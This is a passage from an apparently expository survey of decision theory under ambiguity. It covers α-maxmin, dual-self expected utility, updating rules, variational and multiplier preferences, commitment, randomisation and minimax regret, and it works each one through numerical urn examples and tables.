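Let the prize have utility 1, let P contain every belief about the urn, and let α be 0.7. For any bet on at least one colour but not all ten, some belief in P makes losing certain and another makes winning certain. Each such bet is therefore worth 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. If all ten colours were equally likely, a bet on one colour would be worth 0.1 and a bet on five would be worth 0.5. *Boolean Representations of Preferences under Ambiguity*, an earlier paper by Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2019), has an example that gives the same values with a simpler game, in which Optimism names a colour and guarantees it a chance of at least 0.3,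 and Pessimism distributes the remaining probability.

These numbers reproduce the reversal but imply that a bet on nine colours is no better than a bet on one. A smaller set of beliefs removes this oddity. In the last column below, each belief in P is an equal average of "all colours are equally likely" and some arbitrary belief.

| Colours covered by the bet | Known chance offered instead | Value if P contains all beliefs | Value with the smaller P |
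|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The agent overvalues small chances and undervalues large ones, as people often do when the odds are known. Chandrasekher and colleagues show that, with at least k states, α-maxmin guarantees k-ambiguity aversion for every set P exactly when α is at least 1 − 1/k. With α = 0.7, the guarantee holds for complete hedges of two or three acts but not of four. For example, if the ten colours form four groups and P contains all beliefs, a bet on any one group is worth 0.3, while the hedge gives a known chance of 0.25.

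Neither α-maxmin nor DSEU can explain another common finding, that people who avoid ambiguity when they can win often seek it when they can lose. Losing 100 if the ball is red is the same as losing 100 for certain and winning 100 if the ball is black. Certainty-independence implies that the sure loss lowers the value of the bet by exactly 100. If winning on black is worth 40 to someone, losing on red is worth −60, which is worse than the −50 she assigns to a known even chance of losing 100. She must therefore avoid ambiguity when she can lose as well as when she can win.

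Evidence against expected utility is stronger for some people than for others. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) ran experiments at Berkeley and UCLA to test all the axioms behind expected utility, with known and unknown probabilities. Individual choices were as consistent with expected utility when the probabilities were unknown as when they were known. However, other models had more scope to improve on expected utility when the probabilities were unknown. How well each model did varied considerably between subjects.

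### Familiar and unfamiliar bets

The same person may also seek ambiguity about subjects she knows well and avoid it elsewhere. Experimenters measure this with matching probabilities. The matching probability m(E) of an event E is the known chance of a prize that she finds exactly as good as winning the prize if E occurs. The ambiguity aversion index of E is

AA(E) = 1 − m(E) − m(not E).

The index is zero under expected utility and positive if she avoids ambiguity about E. In the second row of the urn table, it is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, the width of the overlap between the two ranges. In the third row, the ranges are 0.2 apart and the index is −0.2. For any DSEU agent, each of Optimism's sets gives E a range of chances, and the index equals the smallest overlap between any two of these ranges, or minus the largest gap if some of them don't meet.

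In an experiment by Keppe and Weber, German subjects had a positive ambiguity-aversion index on average for bets about American geography and a negative one for bets about German geography. Anantanasuwong and coauthors surveyed investors, with real incentives, about stock market indices. Some investors avoided ambiguity about the foreign index but sought it about the domestic one, which may help explain why many people invest mostly at home. Average AA was also higher for the foreign index, but the difference was fairly small because other investors showed the opposite pattern.

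An α-maxmin agent cannot have both attitudes. If her beliefs give E a chance between l and h, then m(E) = αl + (1 − α)h, and m(not E) = α(1 − h) + (1 − α)(1 − l). Substituting these into the index gives

AA(E) = (2α − 1) × (h − l).

The sign of the index depends only on α, so the index cannot be positive for one event and negative for another. The width of the range affects only the size of the index.

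Chandrasekher and colleagues suggest giving the two selves different sets of beliefs, which they call asymmetric α-maxmin. Suppose Pessimism must accept that the domestic market is equally likely to rise or fall but can put the chance of a foreign rise anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Optimism must accept even odds for the foreign market but can put the chance of a domestic rise anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. If α is one half, a bet on the domestic market in either direction is worth as much as a known chance of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.6. A bet on the foreign market in either direction is worth 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.4.

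DSEU in general is even more flexible. Given any two separate families of uncertain events, each closed under complements, some DSEU agent avoids ambiguity about the first and seeks it about the second. The theory therefore does not predict which topics will feel familiar, so home bias is consistent with it but is not much evidence for it.

### Learning that an event has occurred

Economists commonly assume that when a maxmin agent learns that an event has occurred, she applies Bayes's rule to every belief in her set. This is called prior-by-prior updating. Chandrasekher and colleagues extend it to DSEU by applying Bayes's rule to every belief in each of Optimism's sets.

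They show that one axiom characterises this procedure. After learning E, the agent must find an act f at least as good as a known lottery p exactly when she would have found "f if E occurs, p otherwise" at least as good as p before learning E. The theorem assumes that E matters to her beforehand and that her later ranking is complete, transitive and continuous. The axiom is weaker than full dynamic consistency, which would require the same agreement when p is any act. In the *Supplement to "Dual-Self Representations of Ambiguity Preferences"* (2022), Chandrasekher and colleagues show that full consistency requires the selves to be able to choose their beliefs about which event will occur separately from their beliefs about what happens within each event.

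DSEU has an advantage over α-maxmin when the agent updates beliefs. We can describe the supplement's example with an urn of red, blue and green balls. Two α-maxmin formulas give the value of a bet on red, before and after the agent learns that the ball is not green. In each formula, P contains the two listed beliefs and every belief between them.

| α | Beliefs about red, blue and green | Value before | Value after |
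|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | (5/6, 1/12, 1/12) and (1/6, 5/12, 5/12) | 1/3 | 34/77, about 0.44 |
| 1 | (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The two formulas rank all acts identically beforehand, so we could not infer from any earlier choice which value to expect afterwards. DSEU gives one half in both cases. This agrees with the axiom, because an act that wins on red, loses on blue and gives an even chance on green is worth exactly one half beforehand. The first formula goes wrong because it applies Bayes's rule to the best and worst beliefs separately and then averages the results, whereas DSEU averages the beliefs before applying the rule.

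This matters in applications because α-maxmin remains popular. In *Dynamic Asset Pricing with α-MEU Model* (2025), for example, an investor trades continuously and values her consumption by α-maxmin. She treats her selves at different times as separate players in a game.

### What choices among acts identify

Although her updated ranking is unique, the collection of sets is not. An observer can determine the relevant priors, the beliefs that all of Optimism's sets have in common, and u up to scale and a constant. To compare two collections, Chandrasekher and colleagues replace each set with all the half-spaces that contain it. A half-space consists of all the beliefs under which a particular act has at least a given expected utility. Two collections represent the same ranking exactly when they have the same half-spaces, including limits, and the same u up to rescaling. The half-spaces are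 enough because Pessimism uses only a set's worst case for a given act.

These half-spaces also let us compare how ambiguity-averse two people are. Ann is more ambiguity-averse than Beth exactly when they have the same u and all of Ann's half-spaces are among Beth's, which gives Ann's Optimism fewer moves.

Akita and Nakamura identify more by also observing how the agent ranks lotteries over acts. Such a lottery is a coin toss that settles which act she holds before the state is known. In one of their examples with two states, Optimism can choose any range of width one half for the chance of the first state. A bet of 1 on either state is worth ½, and she ranks all acts as if each state had a known chance of one half. But a fair coin toss between the two bets is worth only ¼ to her, while an expected-utility maximiser would value it at ½. Optimism has to choose one range for both bets, and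 a range that raises the value of one lowers the value of the other by as much.

With this larger ranking, the maximum and minimum are no longer interchangeable. The maximum corresponds to a dislike of tossing the coin before the state is known, and the minimum corresponds to a preference for tossing it afterwards, when it can serve as a hedge. Akita and Nakamura know of few experiments that distinguish the two kinds of toss. Those experiments use Ellsberg's two-colour urn, where their prediction about additional ambiguity does not apply.

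### Other ways to combine the best and worst cases

Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002) studied the same class of rankings before DSEU, in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*. They call one act unambiguously at least as good as another if it remains at least as good when both are mixed with any third act, in any proportion. Under this partial ranking, one act is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every belief in a set C. They interpret C, which coincides with the set of relevant priors in DSEU, as the ambiguity that the agent perceives. Each act's value is a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected utilities over C, where the weight can vary from act to act.

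This separates the ambiguity she perceives from her attitude to it. But many combinations of weights and C violate the axioms, whereas any compact collection of closed and convex sets gives a valid DSEU ranking. Keeping the weights fixed while updating C can lead her to prefer an act that is worse in one state and better in none.

The published version, *Differentiating ambiguity and ambiguity attitude* (2004), gives axioms for the case where the weight is constant. Eichberger, Grant, Kelsey and Koshevoy replied in *The a-MEU Model* that, if there are finitely many states, these axioms hold only for a weight of 0 or 1. This is because the set P in an α-maxmin formula need not be C, the set of relevant priors. Suppose there are three states, P contains all possible beliefs and α = ½. Then no prior in C gives any state a probability above ½. If we use C to calculate the weight on the worst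 case, the weight varies between acts. It is ½ for an act with utilities (1, ½, 0) but 0 for one with utilities (1, 0, 0). Hartmann (2021) later found axioms for every α except ½, which also explain why different pairs of α and P can represent the same ranking.

Other economists changed the relationship between the selves. Xia's *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2020) has the same sequence of moves as DSEU, with an uncertainty-seeking leader and an uncertainty-averse follower. In Chateauneuf, Faro and colleagues' *Alpha-maxmin as an aggregation of two selves* (2024), each self has its own ranking, and consistency conditions between the selves and the agent lead to α-maxmin as a weighted average of the two selves' evaluations. The theory assumes these two rankings, so applying it requires some evidence of each self's preferences.

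Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, require the selves to agree. One act is at least as good as another exactly when both its worst case and its best case are at least as good. If the selves disagree, the agent cannot compare the acts. Suppose the chance of red is between 0.3 and 0.7, and she can win 100 on red or 110 on black. The bet on red is worth between 30 and 70, and the bet on black between 33 and 77, so both selves prefer black. An older rule by Truman Bewley ranks one act above another only if it is better under every belief. It leaves these bets unranked, because the bet on red is better if the chance of red is 0.7. Neither rule can rank a bet on red against a bet on the known urn, which is worth 50.

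An agent who must choose between acts that her partial ranking doesn't compare needs a complete ranking. Bardier and colleagues prove that any complete ranking that respects the partial one and satisfies the DSEU axioms is an asymmetric α-maxmin ranking. The weight α is unique if the partial ranking leaves some acts unranked. Requiring the selves to agree therefore leads back to a special case of DSEU, although neither self moves first.

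*Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) includes a rule under which an agent accepts f over g if any one of her selves approves. Each self has a set of beliefs and approves of choosing f over g if f does at least as well as g under every belief in the set. The agent's ranking need not be transitive, because one self may approve of f over g and another of g over h while none approves of f over h. In DSEU the selves settle on a value for each act on its own, so her ranking is always transitive.

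## Robust choice and the value of commitment under ambiguity

A maxmin agent takes every belief in her set equally seriously and ignores every belief outside it. Robust choice replaces this boundary with a graded penalty. The decision maker, perhaps a central banker setting interest rates, has a model she trusts more than any other but suspects that it is wrong. She imagines an adversary who sees which act she picks and then chooses the model that will determine her payoff. The adversary may choose any model but incurs a larger penalty for less plausible ones.

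### An adversary who pays for bad models

The general form of this rule comes from Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*. The value of an act f is

V(f) = the minimum, over all beliefs p, of [expected utility of f under p + c(p)].

The function c(p) is never negative, and it is zero for at least one belief. The adversary minimises the whole sum, so he rarely chooses a belief with a high c(p). If c is zero inside some set of beliefs and infinite outside it, the formula reduces to maxmin. As in the maxmin rule, u describes the decision maker's attitude to risk, and c now describes her attitude to ambiguity.

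The best-known special case is the multiplier rule, which the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted from robust control theory in engineering. It sets

c(p) = θ × the sum, over all states s, of p(s) × log[p(s)/q(s)],

where q is the model she trusts most. The sum is the relative entropy of p with respect to q, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A high θ means that she trusts q, because even small departures from it are then expensive for the adversary.

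Suppose she can win $100, which has utility 100, if a ball drawn from Ellsberg's unknown urn is red. Her reference model assigns red probability one half, and θ is 100.

| Chance of red the adversary picks | Expected utility of the bet | Cost to the adversary | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 2.0 | 42.0 |
| 0.27 | 27 | 11.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 19.3 | 39.3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 36.8 | 46.8 |

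The adversary does best by choosing a chance of about 0.27, which makes the bet worth 38. A bet on black is also worth 38, and a bet on the known urn is worth 50. These values match most people's answers to Ellsberg's questions.

Solving the minimisation gives V(f) = −θ log(the average of exp(−u/θ) under q). An observer who saw only bets on the unknown urn that paid sure prizes could therefore mistake her for an expected-utility maximiser with a more cautious utility function. Her choices between these bets and bets with known odds reveal the difference. Strzalecki (2008) gives axioms for the multiplier rule and shows how to measure its parameters from choices. In the example, her indifference between colours fixes q at one half, and her indifference between the bet and a known 38 per cent chance of $100 then fixes θ at 100.

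Unlike a maxmin agent, she worries more that her model is wrong when the stakes are higher. If winning has a utility of 10, the bet is worth 4.9 to her, almost the 5 it would be worth if she trusted q completely. If winning has a utility of 1,000, the bet is worth 69, while it would be worth 500 if she trusted q completely.

This violates certainty-independence. She prefers a known 40 per cent chance of $100, worth 40, to the bet on red, worth 38. But if each is mixed with nine parts of a certain $0, the known chance is worth 4 and the bet 4.9, so she prefers the mixture with the bet. Maccheroni and colleagues replace the axiom with a weaker one, under which changing the constant act in both mixtures does not change their ranking if the proportions stay the same. If both mixtures contained a certain $100 instead of $0, each would gain 90, and she would still prefer the one with the bet.

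### Letting Optimism choose the costs

Variational preferences keep uncertainty aversion, so mixing equally good acts never hurts. Chandrasekher and colleagues drop this axiom, as they did for maxmin, and again find that a second self appears. The value of an act becomes

For each cost function c in a collection, we compute the minimum, over all beliefs p, of the sum of c(p) and the expected utility of f under p. W(f) is the maximum of these values over all cost functions in the collection.

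Optimism now chooses a cost function, which assigns a cost to each belief, and Pessimism then chooses the belief. If every cost function is zero on some set of beliefs and infinite elsewhere, the representation reduces to DSEU.

Some of the costs may be negative. The formula requires only that the highest of the cost functions' minimum values is zero. Negative costs are needed to represent someone who *likes* ambiguity. Optimism can offer Pessimism a single model, a 0.73 chance of red, at a cost of −11. The bet on red is then worth 73 − 11 = 62, which is as far above 50 as the cautious agent's 38 is below it. Optimism gives up the 11 for using a model so far from q.

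Castagnoli, Cattelan and coauthors (2021) studied the case in which the lowest cost under *every* function is zero. This requirement adds a mild liking for hedges. If an act is at least as good as a known lottery, a mixture of the two must also be at least as good as the lottery. The agent who likes ambiguity violates this condition. She finds the bet on red as good as a known 62 per cent chance of $100, but she values an equal mixture of them at only 59, because the mixture halves her stake in the unknown urn.

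The dual-self variational formula can account for both of Machina's examples, including the one with 51 balls that DSEU cannot explain. But like DSEU, it cannot explain why people who avoid ambiguity about gains often seek it about losses, because adding a sure loss to every bet lowers the value of each by the same amount.

In their most general theorem, Chandrasekher and colleagues keep independence only for known lotteries. Optimism picks a function G from a collection, Pessimism picks a belief p, and the payoff is G(expected utility of f under p, p). G can depend on the level of expected utility, so the model can treat gains and losses differently. For example, an agent might take the square root of the utility in each state, average the roots with equal weights and square the result, and do the same with the size of a loss. Winning 100 on red would then be worth 25 and losing 100 on red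 −25, so she would avoid ambiguity for gains and seek it for losses. Because the model is so flexible, the theorem excludes very little behaviour beyond violations of completeness, transitivity, continuity and monotonicity.

### Commitment without temptation

All these rules assign a value to an act before anything is known about the state. If information arrives before the final choice, ambiguity can make someone want to commit in advance even if nothing tempts them.

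An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. One ball will be drawn, and a woman will learn whether it is yellow. If it is, she wins a prize worth 1. Otherwise she must bet on red or black, and she wins the same prize if she is right. She follows the maxmin rule, considers every possible mix of black and yellow, and updates each belief by Bayes's rule.

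| | Range of chances of winning | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Beforehand, committing to red | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Beforehand, committing to black | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| After yellow is ruled out, betting on red | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| After yellow is ruled out, betting on black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |

Beforehand, black is the better plan because it hedges yellow. She wins on either colour, and together they make up exactly 60 balls. Once yellow is ruled out, she loses that hedge and prefers red, because the urn might contain no black balls. If she foresees this switch, keeping the choice open is worth only 1/3 to her, and she would pay up to 1/3 to bind herself to black.

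Her tastes, her set of priors and her decision rule never change. Someone with cold feet wants to commit because her beliefs will become more pessimistic as the choice approaches, but this woman would want to commit even without that change.

She wants to commit because yellow pays a prize. If yellow paid nothing, red would be worth 1/3 and black 0 both before and after the news, and she would have no reason to commit. An observer can use this to tell her apart from an expected-utility maximiser who expects to be tempted by red. The prize for yellow doesn't affect how the maximiser compares red with black, so her wish to commit would be the same whether or not yellow paid.

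### Planning around a change of mind

Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, uses a version of this urn to study consistent planning, Strotz's advice to choose the best plan that one will actually follow. Suppose there is also a safe alternative that pays 1/2 if the ball is red or black and 1 if it is yellow, so its worst case is 1/2. A woman who believed that she would stick to black would turn it down, because the worst case of her plan would be 2/3. A consistent planner knows that she will switch to red, which lowers the worst case to 1/3, so she takes the safe alternative.

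Nobody can observe what she believes about her later choices. Economists have usually described consistent planning as a game between a person's successive selves. Siniscalchi instead derives it from a single ranking of decision trees, made at the start. A decision tree is a menu whose options can lead to further menus, depending on what happens. In the example, she strictly prefers committing to black over committing to red, but is indifferent between committing to red and keeping both options. She must therefore expect to choose red.

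This inference fails if she is indifferent between the two commitments, because every comparison is then a tie. Siniscalchi's general procedure avoids this by pairing each bet with a sure prize. Suppose that, once yellow is ruled out, she will choose between a bet on red and a prize worth y. Beforehand, she values this choice exactly as she would value a commitment to the prize if y is above 1/3, and a commitment to red if y is below 1/3. The switch at 1/3 shows that she will value red at 1/3. For black the switch comes at 0, so she will choose red over black.

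Three main axioms characterise consistent planning:

- Removing options that she will strictly reject later makes no difference to her now.
- If she will be indifferent among her later options, she ranks the tree as if she could settle the choice one step earlier.
- Inferior options that are available immediately neither help nor hurt.

The last of these excludes temptation at the moment of choice, so any remaining wish to commit comes from a difference between her present and future rankings. The axioms put almost no restriction on how she ranks plans, so they apply equally to someone who changes her mind because she has the preferences described in Allais's paradox.

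Consistent planning has a consequence that critics have called paradoxical, which is that a sophisticated person may refuse free information. Siniscalchi explains it as a trade-off between information and commitment. Suppose a woman wins 1 if she correctly names a hidden letter, A or B, and she can first see a signal that gives the right letter with a known probability of 80 per cent. Her beliefs range between two extremes:

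| | Signal A, letter A | Signal A, letter B | Signal B, letter A | Signal B, letter B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One extreme | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The other extreme | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Without the signal, naming either letter is worth 0.1 in the worst case. If she can commit to following the signal, she wins 80 per cent of the time under every belief, so the signal is worth 0.7 to her.

If she cannot commit, she always goes against the signal, even though it is usually right. After she sees an A, the chance that the letter really is A may be anything from 0 to 8/9, while the chance that it is B is at least 1/9, so she names B. By the same reasoning, she names A after seeing a B. She wins 20 per cent of the time, and the signal is then worth only 0.1. In other examples, being unable to commit does enough harm that a consistent planner would pay not to receive the information.

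One can take this as a reason to offer commitment along with information, as Siniscalchi's analysis suggests, or as evidence that the way she updates is flawed.

### Restricting the priors

In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2002) remove the conflict by requiring dynamic consistency. If two plans are the same until the agent next learns something, and she will then find one at least as good as the other whatever she learns, she must find it at least as good now. Epstein and Schneider prove that a maxmin agent who satisfies this axiom and more standard ones updates every prior by Bayes's rule and has a *rectangular* set of priors.

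A set of priors is rectangular if combining one prior's probabilities for what she will learn next with another's probabilities for what follows always gives a prior in the set. For the urn, the set must allow any prior's probability that the ball is yellow to be paired with any other prior's odds of red against black if it is not. The urn's natural set is not rectangular, because the number of yellow balls determines the odds of red against black.

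In Epstein and Schneider's version of the urn, the chance of black lies between 1/6 and 1/2. The smallest rectangular set containing these priors also contains beliefs under which the chance of red is anywhere from 1/5 to 5/9, although she knows it is 1/3.

| Bet | Worst case, original set | Worst case, rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| Beforehand: win on black or yellow | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| Beforehand: win on red or yellow | 1/2 | 1/2 |
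| After yellow is ruled out: win on black | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| After yellow is ruled out: win on red | 2/5 | 2/5 |

With the rectangular set, she prefers red both before and after the news, so she has no use for commitment. But before the news, she no longer prefers the bet on black or yellow, which is the choice Ellsberg's urn was designed to illustrate. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge this drawback and conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings.

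They find it natural in most of macroeconomics and finance, where people form beliefs one step at a time. For example, an investor may think that a price will rise or fall by one unit each day, and that the chance of a rise is between 0.4 and 0.6 whatever happened before. Any such list of one-step beliefs generates exactly one rectangular set. The set depends on the order in which information arrives. If the woman first learned whether the ball was red, instead of whether it was yellow, her original priors would already be rectangular.

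Epstein and Schneider also distinguish the probability laws that a person considers possible from the priors in the formula. She need not believe that the extra priors describe the urn, since they may only reflect how she reasons backwards from later choices. This makes the rectangular set easier to accept, but it also means that we cannot read the set as a description of her information.

Hansen and Sargent's robust control raises the same problem. In one version, the adversary may pick any model within a fixed relative entropy of the reference model, and the set of these models is not rectangular. According to Epstein and Schneider, Hansen and Sargent's rule for updating the set ensures that the decision maker carries out the plan that was optimal at the start. Comparisons between other plans can still reverse.

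A third response is to let her later preferences depend on what would have happened if the ball had been yellow. She could then stick to black because it was part of a good overall plan. This keeps both Ellsberg's choice and dynamic consistency but gives up the principle that only outcomes that are still possible should matter. We can therefore learn something about how a person chooses from whether she would pay to be bound to black, since neither a woman with rectangular priors nor one who can stick to her plan would do so.

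### Does a coin toss hedge?

A larger menu of acts can hurt someone who dislikes ambiguity, as in the three-colour urn, but it can also help her if she can randomise over it. Raiffa used this to criticise the majority of Ellsberg's respondents, who preferred the known urn. He argued that anyone who lets a fair coin pick which colour to bet on has a perfect hedge and no reason for that preference.

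Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, objects that this argument assumes the person believes the toss removes the ambiguity. The person could equally reason that, once the coin has landed, she will hold a bet on red or a bet on black, and she dislikes both. The argument also assumes that she can choose the colour and that she will follow the result of the toss.

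Saito values a menu of acts by

U(A) = the maximum, over all ways of randomising over A, of [δ × (maxmin value of the mixed act) + (1 − δ) × (average of the acts' maxmin values)].

The number δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much she believes randomising protects her. Suppose she thinks the chance of red lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so a bet on either colour is worth 30 and a perfect hedge is worth 50. If δ is one half, the menu {bet on red, bet on black} is worth 40. The second bet adds 10 points to the menu's value, half of the 20 that a perfect hedge would add, and we can infer δ from this ratio. The method needs only her ranking of menus, so it works even if she does all her randomising in her head.

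If δ is 0, the ranking satisfies Kreps's benchmark condition on unions, so having a choice of colour is worth no more than the better bet. If δ is 1, she is indifferent between a menu and its convex hull, like Dekel and colleagues' agent. For values in between, neither condition holds. Under Saito's main new axiom, Dominance, menu A is at least as good as menu B if, for every randomisation over B, there is one over A that is at least as good whether or not randomising hedges.

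This affects how we interpret experiments that let subjects pick their own colour. A woman whose range is 0 to 1 and whose δ is 0.8 also values the choice of colour at 40, although she values a bet on red alone at 0. The two women look equally averse to ambiguity if they can choose the colour, but very different if the experimenter chooses it.

Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, explain partial protection by the order in which nature moves. Nature picks a scenario, which is a set of priors, before the person acts, and picks a prior from that scenario after she acts. Randomising protects her against the first move but not the second. If the coin is fair, three collections of scenarios give the following values.

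| Scenarios for the chance of red | Bet on either colour | Coin toss between the two bets |
|---|---|---|
| One range, 0.3 to 0.7 | 30 | 30 |
| Two ranges, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7 | 30 | 40 |
| Any single chance from 0.3 to 0.7 | 30 | 50 |

For acts without randomisation, the rule is the same as maxmin, so all three rows match for the single bets. The collection resembles the one in DSEU, but here nature picks the set to her disadvantage, whereas in DSEU Optimism picks it in her favour.

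Experimenters often pay subjects for one decision drawn at random, and this draw can act as a hedge. A subject who bets on red in one question and on black in another has in effect tossed a coin between them. Baillon and colleagues tested whether people hedge in this way in *Randomize at your own Risk* (2022). Their results suggest that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects treated their decisions as a single problem and the rest considered each one separately. Experimenters who pay this way may therefore classify some ambiguity-averse people as ambiguity-neutral.

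Raiffa also thought that people might change their answers with more practice. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, found that subjects did not fully understand the choices they faced. But when the experimenters explained the choices further, subjects moved towards what models of ambiguity aversion predict, even where expected utility predicted otherwise. This is evidence that ambiguity aversion is not just confusion.

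### When an act's value depends on its menu

In every rule so far, an act has a value of its own, and a menu's value is built from the values of its acts. Under minimax regret, how an act is evaluated depends on what else is on the menu. An act's regret in a state is the best result available from the menu in that state minus the act's own result. The rule picks the act whose largest regret across states is smallest.

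Halpern and Leung (2018), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, illustrate it with a robot that falls down some stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. Either one or ten cupcakes break, depending on the height of the stairs, and the client will accept at most one broken cupcake.

| Act | One broken | Ten broken | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 |
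| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Open the box and check | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 |

Minimax regret recommends checking, while maxmin with no information about the stairs recommends going back.

If there are probabilities, the rule compares acts by their worst-case expected regret over a set of beliefs. With a single belief, it agrees with expected utility, because the average of the best results in hindsight is the same for every act on the menu. Halpern and Leung also multiply the expected regret under each belief by a weight, which lets the robot learn. If it starts with equal weights and a passer-by reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact, the weight on ten broken falls to about 0.39, because this news is about 2.6 times as likely if only one cupcake is broken. The weighted regret of continuing is now about 3,900, less than the 4,999 for checking, so the robot continues. If it only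 applied Bayes's rule to each hypothesis, the news would change nothing, because there would still be one broken cupcake under one hypothesis and ten under the other.

Hayashi and Stoye found axioms for the unweighted rule. Any such axioms must allow the ranking of two acts to change with the menu. Suppose the robot can only go back or check. The largest regret is 5,001 for going back and 4,999 for checking, so it checks. Now add an insurance claim that pays 1,000 if ten cupcakes are broken and costs 8,000 if only one is. The claim's largest regret is 13,001, so the robot never makes it. But the claim is the best act if ten are broken, so adding it raises the largest regret of checking to 5,999, and the robot goes back instead.

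The rule therefore does not supply a utility over menus. If we ranked menus by their smallest possible regret, every singleton menu would have zero regret, so being forced to continue would be as good as being forced to go back. We would then have no commitment utility to start from. Sarver avoids this by valuing single options by expected utility and subtracting regret only when a menu offers alternatives.

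We could instead let the baker rank menus by the worst-case payoff of whatever the robot will choose. The menu {go back, check} is then worth −4,999, and the insurance claim alone is worth −8,000. Their union is worth 0, because adding the claim makes the robot go back. The union is better than both menus, which violates Set Betweenness. It also violates Sophistication, because adding the claim improves the menu even though the robot doesn't choose it.
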